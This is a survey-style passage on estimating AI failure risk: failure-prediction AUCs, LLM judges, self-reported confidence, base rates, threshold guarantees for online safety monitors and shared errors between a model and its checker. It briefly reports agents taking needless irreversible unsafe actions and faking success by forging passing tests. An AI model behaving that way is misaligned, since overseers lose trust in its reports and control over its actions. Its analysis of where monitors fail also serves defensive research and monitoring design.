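Even a high AUC can give the wrong idea of what an assessor can do. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two software tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. An assessor that knows only these success rates has an AUC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task, because it gives all ten runs of a task the same score.

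Such an assessor can help an operator decide which tasks to give the agent, but not whether to stop a run already under way. In large collections of repeated runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that over 99.93% of the pairs of runs behind a typical AUC compared different tasks or different models. When they compared runs of the same task by the same model, monitors that read the first few steps had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.55. In a simulation with a fixed budget, stopping doubtful runs early helped only once this AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. For some agents, the signal got stronger later in the run, when stopping would save less.

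In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) found the same weakness with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified. A difficulty score based only on how often 16 other models failed a task had an AUC of 0.92. Predictors that read the agent's actions had an AUC of about 0.62, and adding them to the difficulty score and the model's name produced no measurable improvement.

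How operators should respond to an alarm depends on the cause of the likely failure. If the task is too hard, they should stop or ask a person. If the model is weak, they should switch to a stronger one, and if a capable model has had a bad run, they should try again. An assessor that mostly measures difficulty will raise alarms on the tasks where trying again is least likely to work.

Choosing a model for each task from its description also helped little. A router that did this gained only 0.41 points over always using the best model, with a margin of error that included zero. The best model solved 76.8% of the tasks, and 86.8% were solved by at least one of the seven models, so perfect routing could apparently have gained ten points. Tasks that none of the seven models solved accounted for 45% of all failures. Passing every failed task to a second model gained 6.9 points, but this assumed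 that the operator knew which runs had failed.

Some of the remaining failures have no pattern for an assessor to learn. Shi and Assunção also analysed repeated runs by two older Llama models and found that differences between runs of the same task by the same model accounted for 42% of the variation in results, and task difficulty for 53%. If an agent solves a task in half its attempts, an assessor that sees only the task can correctly report a 50% chance of success every time, but it can't identify which attempts will fail.

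### Judging an output against a rubric

An assessor that sees a system's output has more evidence than one that sees only the input. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained a language model to predict whether other models would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. Its accuracy rose by about seven percentage points when it saw the chosen answer as well as the question. It rose further when it saw the full response, because a model's wording also helps indicate whether its answer is right.

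A language model can do this job without special training if it receives instructions. The judge usually receives the user's request, the subject system's output and a rubric, and returns a score, often with a short explanation. Xiao and colleagues used a simpler form. They asked the judge a yes-or-no question, whether the response was correct, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score.

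The rubrics in the general-scales study are a useful model for rating risk, and the researchers suggest extending them to safety. Each rubric describes what to rate, defines levels from 0 to "5 or more", and gives three examples for each level. For a medical chatbot, level 0 might mean that following the answer could not harm anyone, level 3 that it could delay treatment, and level 5 that it could kill. A judge using this rubric would rate a wrong dose of a heart drug as far more serious than a wrong date for the drug's invention, while an assessor trained only on whether answers were right or wrong would treat the two mistakes alike.

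The severity score is only one of the two parts of expected harm, as defined in the first section, so the operator should also ask for a separate score for the probability that the answer is wrong.

To validate a judge, developers have several people score the same sample of outputs independently. They measure how well the people agree with one another, and then how well the judge agrees with them. A plain percentage can be misleading when dangerous outputs are rare. If people mark 10 of 100 answers as dangerous, a judge that never marks any agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

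$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that marks nothing has $p_o = p_e = 0.90$, so its kappa is 0. Suppose another judge marks ten answers, six of which people also marked. It agrees with people on 92 answers, only two more than the judge that marks nothing, but its expected chance agreement is lower, at $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$. Its kappa is therefore $0.10 / 0.18$, or about 0.56.

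The general-scales study compared its language model's ratings with people's in roughly this way, but the ratings were of how demanding questions are. The 80% agreement in the MT-Bench study was about which of two answers people preferred. Neither result shows that a judge can rate danger. Many researchers also use judges to mark test answers, as Xiao and colleagues did, but those judges are given the correct answer, which a judge in a running system doesn't have. A developer who wants a risk judge therefore has to collect human ratings of outputs from the actual application. Using several judges doesn't replace those ratings, because the judges can all give the same wrong answer.

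### Asking the subject system instead

Asking the subject system how confident it is would take less compute, but another model can be a better judge of its answers. Xiao and colleagues tested whether models have an advantage in judging themselves, as people do when they know they are guessing. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's results. When the models saw only the questions, neither had an advantage in predicting itself. When they also saw the answers, Qwen predicted even Llama's mistakes better than Llama did. Qwen knew more of the correct answers, and that mattered more than having produced the response.

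Xiao and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on the past results of eight models. It predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct with an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own confidence. This comparison favors the smaller model because Llama had no training for the task. In a fairer comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether its own answers were correct had an AUC of 0.835, while the model trained on all eight models' results had an AUC of 0.867 for the same answers.

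Untrained outside judges had no consistent advantage over models judging their own answers. Qwen3-32B was better than Llama3.1-8B at judging Llama's answers (AUC 0.833 against 0.805), but slightly worse than Gemma3-27B at judging Gemma's (0.725 against 0.738). An outside assessor is useful mainly because of the record it learns from. That training did not fully carry over to a new set of trivia questions, where the trained assessor still ranked answers well but had a calibration error of 0.105. The researchers reduced the error to 0.031 by adjusting the assessor's probabilities using 5% of the new data.

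A model's stated confidence can predict whether its answer is right very well or hardly at all, depending on the task. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and found AUCs of 0.956 and 0.937. These figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors. Rewording the confidence question without changing its meaning moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small study in which models tried to match answers to authors of different ages, Claude Fable 5's confidence correlated only 0.12 with being right. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong.

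For agents, it matters a lot when the prediction is made. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer research questions, most of which required long web searches, and state their confidence at every step. Their final confidence had an average AUC of 0.85, but halfway through, neither confidence nor any other signal tested was above 0.60. The agents kept switching lines of search, so their early confidence often referred to a plan they later dropped. The researchers recommend letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again.

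Developers can train a model to assess itself before it answers, but *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this training can change which questions the model can solve. Probes avoid this problem. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a linear probe, the kind Anthropic uses to detect jailbreaks, to predict success from a model's internal values before it writes anything. Outsiders can't read the internal values of a closed model, so *Scout Before You Route* (2026) predicts how larger models will do from the internal values of a small model as it reads the prompt.

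### Rare failures and misleading labels

Learned assessors need examples of failure, and a good system produces few. If a system fails once in 10,000 cases, a record as large as the general-scales study's 16,108 questions would contain one or two failures, too few to learn from. Engineers can create more failures by making the inputs harder, as Vardal and colleagues did with haze and blur. But the assessor then learns about failures caused by haze and blur, which may have little in common with the rare failures that occur on the road.

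The record can also count a harmful run as a success. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports a safety audit of agent runs that found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk, so a check on its stated reasoning would probably have missed these actions too. Some agents also faked success, for example by forging a passing test. If $v$ records only whether the task appeared complete, the assessor will learn to give such runs a high chance of success.

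## Combining the checks into a risk estimate and a decision

An operator who runs several checks must combine their alarms into one estimate of how likely the subject system is to be wrong, then decide what to do. Bayes' rule gives the estimate from three numbers: how common failures are, how often the check raises an alarm when there is a failure, and how often it raises one when there is no failure.

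Suppose a sign reader misreads 1% of signs, and a check raises an alarm on 80% of the misread signs and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 signs, the reader gets 100 wrong, and the check catches 80 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 correct readings. Only 80 of the 575 alarms are real, or about 14%:

$$P(F \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(A \mid F)\,P(F) + P(A \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.14$$

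Several checks are easier to combine using odds. The odds of a failure start at 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, $0.80/0.05 = 16$, which is the probability of an alarm when there is a failure divided by the probability when there isn't. A second, independent alarm multiplies them by 16 again, giving odds of 256 to 99, or a probability of about 72%. A check that raises no alarm multiplies the odds by $0.20/0.95$, or about 0.21.

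| Result | If 1 case in 100 is a failure | If 1 case in 10,000 is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One check, alarm | 14% | 0.16% |
| Two independent checks, both alarm | 72% | 2.5% |
| Two independent checks, one alarm | 3.3% | 0.03% |
| Two independent checks, no alarm | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| Two checks that always agree, both alarm | 14% | 0.16% |

When two checks always flag the same cases, the second alarm adds no information. Two checks are independent if one's result doesn't help predict the other's, among the failures and among the correct cases separately. Most real pairs fall between these extremes, so an operator who multiplies likelihood ratios without measuring the overlap will usually overestimate the risk after two alarms.

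The last column could describe attacks on a chatbot. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks, and one check flags 80 of them along with about 50,000 harmless inputs. Requiring alarms from two independent checks still flags about 2,500 harmless inputs along with 64 attacks.

People tend to overlook base rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls this base rate neglect and illustrates it with breast cancer screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, but only about 7% of women with one positive result have cancer, because only 1% of those screened have it.

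### Rare failures in published tests

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. Published precision figures are often far too high because the test data contains so many failures. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal behaviour in an agent's record of actions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

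The researchers then tested their own detectors. One had an AUC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every real one. Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 4, so the same detector would have a precision of about 0.8 on a test set that was half attacks. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that were difficult to judge moved its precision between 0.039 and 0.117.

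Language-model judges have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for false citations, estimates that if 2% of citations were false, only 4% of the citations GPT-5.1 flagged would be false. A flag would therefore only about double the odds that a citation is false.

A combination of detectors can perform worse than one of them alone. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) studied an ensemble that detects AI-generated images. If 1% of images were generated, the ensemble's precision would be 0.128, while one of its members would have a precision of 0.565 on its own. The ensemble's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high as that member's.

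### Rules for combining alarms

The simplest rules are to act when either check raises an alarm, or only when both do. With the two independent checks from the example, the first rule catches 96% of failures and raises false alarms on 9.75% of correct cases. The second catches 64% and raises false alarms on 0.25%. Which rule is better depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a false alarm.

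*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses the first rule for robots. One score estimates from the current camera image whether the robot is failing, and the other predicts how the situation will look after the robot's next planned movements. In simulated tasks with a control model called OpenVLA, which succeeded in 54% of runs, the combined monitor raised its first alarm on failed runs after 33% of the run on average, compared with 45% and 41% for the two scores alone, counting missed failures as 100%. Combining the scores mainly made alarms earlier, since balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that triggered no alarm) rose only to 0.770, from 0.744 and 0.764. The two scores are not independent, because the same trained scoring layer produces both.

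Other rules add up weak signals over time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of security monitoring, keeps a risk score $r$ for each user or device and updates it with each new signal:

$$r \leftarrow 1 - (1 - r)(1 - w)$$

The weight $w$ is lower for rules that fire often. Three signals, each with a weight of 0.4, raise the score from 0 to 0.40, then 0.64, then 0.78. The score halves every six hours if no new signals arrive. An alert requires a score of at least 0.7 and either two distinct signals or one with a weight of at least 0.5.

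Such a score is useful for ranking cases, but it is not a probability of attack. It starts at zero whatever the actual attack rate, and it falls only with time. The formula also treats signals as independent, even though two different rules can respond to the same harmless event.

The "uncertainty wrapper" aims to give an actual probability of error. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes how it separates three sources of error: use outside the intended conditions, poor input quality, and mistakes the model makes even on good inputs. A decision tree groups test cases by input quality, so one group might be distant signs in rain. Each group gets an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen confidence level. If the model reads all 300 test signs in a group correctly, the 95% upper bound is about 1%.

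A second component estimates the chance that the system is outside its intended conditions, for example from its location. If that chance is 2% and engineers cautiously count every such case as an error, the overall estimate is $1 - 0.98 \times 0.99$, or about 3%. With the tree, a tiny change in distance can move a sign into another group and abruptly change the estimate. The 2022 study addresses this problem. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies the method to models that work with numeric medical data and already have low error rates.

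### Three checks on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues also ran their three runway checks in series. The check on position and attitude comes first, followed by the check on image properties, and both run before the detector. The box check on values inside the network comes last. An image that fails any check goes no further, so this extends the "either alarm" rule to three checks.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training. The standard was strict. The detector's box had to overlap closely with the true outline of the runway, and a missed runway or a single false detection made the whole image count as wrong. By that standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of images. The last column below follows from the published figures:

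| Checks in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Network | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Position and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Position and network | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| Image and network | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
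| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the checks cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the checks complement one another, because the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. The overlap is about what we would expect from independent checks. Three independent checks with the same individual results would have had a combined safety gain of 0.102 and an availability cost of 0.322.

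But the checks rejected 41% of all images, including 39% of those that the detector got right. They caught 48% of the errors, and rejecting 41% of images at random would have caught 41%. Most of the fall in residual hazard therefore came from using fewer images rather than from picking out the bad ones. Among the images that the system still accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Adding the image check to the other two did not lower this rate.

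Independence helped so little because the position and image checks had likelihood ratios close to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios of independent checks, and multiplying ratios close to 1 gives another number close to 1. An alarm from the position check raised the probability of an error from 20.2% to only 22.4%, and an alarm from the image check raised it to only 21.5%. An alarm from the network check raised it to 38%.

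The position check is meant to keep the system within the conditions it was designed for, and a safety authority may want that even where the detector happens to work. Counting all those rejections as a drawback is therefore somewhat harsh. The researchers nevertheless conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

The second test applied five kinds of corruption to the same images, each at three levels of severity. The position check could not help, because the corruption left the recorded position and attitude unchanged. The image check cut the residual hazard to zero in six of the 15 conditions, but a check that always raises an alarm would have done the same. The image check rejected every image in five of those six conditions and 99.8% of them in the other.

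Results varied under the other conditions. In the heaviest fog, the detector was still right on 71% of images, but the image check rejected 95% of all images. Under medium frosted blur, the detector was wrong on 39% of images, and the check caught only 16% of those errors while rejecting 22% of the correct results. The researchers argue that frequent rejection is acceptable for corrupted images because they are rare in practice. That argument is reasonable for a brief burst of sensor noise, but much less so for an aircraft that has to land in fog.

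### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Most checks produce a score, and someone has to choose which scores trigger an alarm. This is harder when the assessor scores every step of a long calculation, because false alarms add up. With an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, the check would flag 64% of correct 20-step calculations.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the threshold for whole sequences instead. An outside model gives each step a safety score, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. A safe sequence therefore causes a false alarm exactly when its lowest score is below $\lambda$. The operator collects sequences that are known to be safe and picks the highest threshold that satisfies

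$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

Here $n$ is the number of safe sequences, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of them that the threshold would flag, and $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 199 safe sequences and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine. With 19 sequences, it cannot flag any. With fewer than 19, no threshold that could raise an alarm meets the condition.

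This procedure keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, so an operator with an unlucky set could exceed the limit. A stricter version uses an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate. For 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%, an exact binomial calculation lets the threshold flag at most four of the 199 sequences. The stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures.

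In one experiment, the researchers monitored two language models' step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved 26%. The scores came from a separate model trained to grade mathematical reasoning. The guarantees held for both versions of the threshold. Both versions flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. A more complex statistical method caught more of the wrong solutions, but much later. One variant of that method also exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral when the limit was 5% and when it was 10%.

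The guarantee covers false alarms, but the share of failures the monitor catches depends on the score. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions using the grading model's scores. It caught about half using Mistral's own word probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to collect. In tests on harmful content, the monitor caught nearly everything when a safety model trained on the same kind of data supplied the scores. It caught less than 80% when a general-purpose safety model scored conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers.

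Schirmer and colleagues can also guarantee a limit on missed failures by choosing the lowest threshold that meets it. A strict limit makes false alarms frequent. An operator can choose which error rate to control, but lowering both requires a better score.

Both guarantees assume that the calibration sequences resemble those the system will produce in use. A new kind of user or an attacker can break that assumption. A guaranteed false-alarm rate also doesn't determine precision, the share of alarms that are real, because precision also depends on how often the model is wrong. If a check catches 90% of errors and has a 30% false-alarm rate, about 90% of its alarms would be real for Mistral, which was wrong very often, but about 3% would be real for a model that is wrong 1% of the time.

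When failures are rare, staff time may therefore be the practical limit. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle. Its combined detector caught 63% of failed agent runs with a 10% false-alarm rate. At least 97% of its alerts on the test set were real failures, but 87% of the runs in that set had failed. If only 1% of runs failed, about 6% of alerts would be real failures. A team that can review 200 alerts a day from 100,000 runs needs a false-alarm rate of no more than 0.2%, however few failures the detector catches at that setting.

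### CENTRY and the source of the risk

An alarm about the subject system's behaviour does not identify the cause. CENTRY, Banerjee and Raju's proposal for continual risk estimation, tries to work out whether the data, the hardware or the model is responsible. The assessor receives only the subject system's inputs and actions. It represents the risk from each source as a hidden state that changes slowly, and uses a fourth, faster-changing state for the ordinary course of the interaction. The difference in speed is meant to distinguish temporary anomalies from lasting problems.

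The assessor repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. **Predict.** It calculates how probable each possible next interaction is.
2. **Surprise.** It measures how improbable the actual interaction was, as the negative logarithm of its predicted probability.
3. **Explain.** It updates the four hidden states to fit what happened and converts the three slow ones into risk ratings between 0 and 1.
4. **Learn.** It adjusts its own model and its policy for intervening.

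After the third step, the assessor compares each source's rating with its risk budget, the most risk the operator will accept from that source. If a rating exceeds the budget, the assessor changes something about the subject system, such as which documents it can search, how much computing it can use or which model answers. A surprising answer alone does not trigger an intervention, because surprise is not a reliable sign of harm.

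Banerjee and Raju state eight assumptions. The assessor can observe every input and action but not the system's internal workings, and nobody can observe the three risks directly. The risks change more slowly than the interaction does. There is an interface for changing the data, hardware or model, and those changes influence later behaviour without fully determining it. Each source has a budget, and the system keeps running throughout. The interface is a demanding requirement, because a customer who rents a model over the internet may be able to change the documents it searches but probably not the hardware it runs on.

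The assistant in the worked example answers clinicians' questions about medicines. When asked about taking two medicines together, it replies that no special review or monitoring is needed. The assessor had predicted a 96% chance of a more cautious answer and a 4% chance of a confident one without sources. The reply is of the second kind, so its surprise is $-\ln 0.04 = 3.22$, which is above the threshold of 2.50 for further investigation.

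In the example, the hidden state for data risk has an assumed mean of 0.50 and standard deviation of 0.25. The risk rating is the probability that this state is above zero. Zero is two standard deviations below the mean, so the rating is 0.977. The ratings for hardware and model are 0.011 and 0.036. Only the data rating exceeds its threshold of 0.3. Because the data rating is also above 0.9, the assessor chooses the strongest response available. The assessor switches off a poorly documented source and requires two independent approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer.

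Finally, the example uses the rule $z_{\text{new}} = 0.3z - 0.55$, plus some noise, to forecast the data state after the intervention. The mean falls to −0.40 and the rating to about 0.02.

This example illustrates the calculation but does not show that the method works. Banerjee and Raju chose the numbers and the forecasting rule for illustration, and the rule already assumes that the intervention succeeds. The assessor neither establishes that the original answer was wrong nor observes the poor source. It attributes the problem to the data because its training records are supposed to include a similar case in which disabling such a source helped.

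The paper acknowledges that behaviour alone may not identify the source. A confident answer without citations could result from a bad document, a new model version or a changed setting. The paper therefore describes its division of risk into three parts as an operational approximation, not a claim that each part has a separate, identifiable effect. To learn to distinguish these causes, the assessor needs records from controlled experiments, audits or incident investigations. The paper also warns against training the assessor on its own unverified explanations.

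CENTRY's 28 theorems depend on strong assumptions. One bounds the probability of exceeding any budget over a fixed period, provided the assessor's probability estimates are accurate to within a known margin. If the total is kept to 5% for three sources over ten steps, an even split allows each source about 0.17% per step. Estimates that small are hard to verify without a lot of data. Another theorem bounds how long it takes to detect a lasting change, but it assumes that the assessor's model incorporates the new conditions from the moment they begin, which removes much of the difficulty of detection. Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested the framework experimentally.

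### Choosing a response

A probability of failure does not determine a response until someone has put a cost on each outcome. Suppose acting on a misread sign does 100 units of harm on average. Slowing down costs 1 unit and reduces the harm to 20. Handing over to the driver costs 10 units and, if the driver is ready, avoids the harm. For two checks like those at the start of this section, the expected costs are:

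| Alarms | Chance of error | Carry on | Slow down | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | **0.04** | 1.0 | 10 |
| One of two | 3.3% | 3.3 | **1.7** | 10 |
| Both, independent | 72% | 72 | 15 | **10** |
| Both, but always together | 14% | 14 | **3.8** | 10 |

With these penalties, the car should carry on below a 1.25% chance of error, slow down between 1.25% and 45%, and hand over control above 45%. An engineer who wrongly assumed that the checks were independent would have the car hand over control when slowing down was enough. More serious consequences lower both limits, so the car should act on weaker evidence when the sign might be a stop sign than when it might be a speed limit.

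A poor alarm can still be useful if the response to it is mild. If the chance of an attack is only 0.16% after an alarm, blocking the user isn't justified, but a second, more careful check can be, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifier. Schirmer and colleagues suggest that an alarm could stop text generation, call a stronger verifier or bring in a person. For robots, Liu and colleagues list stopping, replanning, switching to a fallback and asking for help as possible responses.

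Stopping is not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a robot may be balancing, carrying a load or in contact with someone when the alarm sounds. It may first have to put down the load or step back, so engineers need to plan the lowest-risk way to end each task. The fallback also has to be available. Handing control to a sleeping driver is a poor choice, and the table's cost of 10 units would then be far too low.

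### When the assessor stops working

An assessor can crash, lose its input or answer too late, so it is dangerous to treat its silence as a sign that all is well. In the example, silence from one working check lowers the chance of an error from 1% to 0.21%, but silence from a crashed check is not evidence, so the chance stays at 1%. Engineers can tell a working check from a crashed one by having it send a regular signal that it is running and treating a late or missing signal as a fault.

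Designers must also decide in advance what the subject system may do when its assessor is unavailable. A service that drafts letters can hold its output until the assessor is available again. A car at motorway speed cannot wait, so it may need to slow down, keep a larger distance and ask the driver to take over. If the subject system continues as normal, it stays available, but the residual hazard rises to its full error rate.

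If an assessor stops working, the system it checks may be failing too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that duplicate parts may share software, communications, calibration or a power supply. If the sign reader and its check share a damaged camera cable, the check is most likely to fail when the reader is also unreliable. So when the check fails, the chance of a reading error is higher than the usual 1%. If it is 5%, carrying on would cost 5 units in the example and slowing down would cost 2, so the car should slow down even though no check has raised an alarm.

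## Errors that the assessor and the subject system share

A damaged camera cable can disable both a sign reader and the system that checks it, but two systems that share no parts can also fail on the same case. If the reader mistakes a faded 80 for a 30, a second model that looks at the same image may do so too. When both systems accept the same false claim, which is called false agreement, no alarm sounds and the car acts on the wrong label.

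### How often both are wrong

Suppose the subject system and the assessor each decide whether a road sign shows a speed limit of 30. Let $E_1$ be 1 when the subject system is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define $E_2$ the same way for the assessor. The averages of $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the joint failure rate, $J$.

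The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is $J - p_1p_2$. The error correlation $r$ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Solving for $J$ gives

$$J = p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) apply this formula to pairs of language models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They also point out that $J$ can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because the systems can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong.

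Here are the results for a subject system that is wrong on 10% of cases and an assessor that is wrong on 5%:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Subject system's errors caught | False alarms | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 95% | 4.5% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 75% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 50% | 0% | 5% |

The error rates are the same in every row, but the joint failure rate is ten times as high in the last row as in the first. If the two systems swapped roles, coverage would fall from 90% to 51% to zero down the rows. An assessor weaker than the subject system can therefore miss all of that system's errors.

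The last two columns could mislead an operator. As the errors overlap more, false alarms and disagreements both become rarer, so an operator without ground truth could easily conclude that both systems had improved.

The formula is exact for false agreement only when there are two possible answers. With more, both models can be wrong and still disagree. If one reads an 80 as a 30 and the other reads it as a 60, the disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong.

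### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers encountered shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates to 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the majority result becomes the output. According to the blog, people have begun experimenting with the idea again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions.

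Multi-version programming assumes that programs written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The assumption mattered because the Airbus A310 already used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. The Swedish railways similarly turned signals around Gothenburg red when two programs disagreed. Neither system could detect an error that both programs made in the same way.

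Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

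The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. If versions with those failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. If those two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

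The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. At least two programmers missed one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not find that the specification had caused any of the shared mistakes. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, they got surprisingly similar answers.

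The experiment used one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded that several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, and that engineers should not assume independence when lives are at stake, but not that extra versions are useless.

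### Cases that are hard for everyone

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained how programs could fail together even if their authors never communicated. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programs people might write that fail on input $x$. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability $p$, the average of $\theta(x)$. Two programs chosen separately both fail on a given input with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so over all inputs

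$$J = E[\theta(X)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than $p^2$, though nobody copied anybody.

Suppose one sign in ten is dirty, and that 55% of readers misread any given dirty sign, while 5% misread any given clean one. The average error rate is $0.1 \times 0.55 + 0.9 \times 0.05$, or 10%. Two readers chosen at random are both wrong on $0.1 \times 0.55^2 + 0.9 \times 0.05^2$, or 3.25% of signs, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is 0.25 across all signs, but zero among dirty signs alone or clean signs alone.

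Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects voting. They considered programs that fail on 0.02% of inputs on average, where no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. In their model, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. They made up the distribution of difficulty because nobody had measured one.

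Voting can make a system worse on some inputs. If 60% of possible programs fail on an input, a larger panel is more likely to contain a majority that gets it wrong, even if adding versions helps on all other inputs.

The model assumes that every team draws from the same pool of possible programs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to teams that use different development methods, and finds that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. In the example, one kind of reader may fail because of dirt and another because of glare.

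Testing can't establish whether two very reliable systems fail independently. Two independent programs that each fail once in 100,000 runs should fail together once in 10 billion runs, and few teams could run enough tests to check. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

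### Language models that give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of language models make the same mistakes. They collected the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another, called Helm. For each pair, they looked only at the questions that both models got wrong. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, which offers more wrong answers per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

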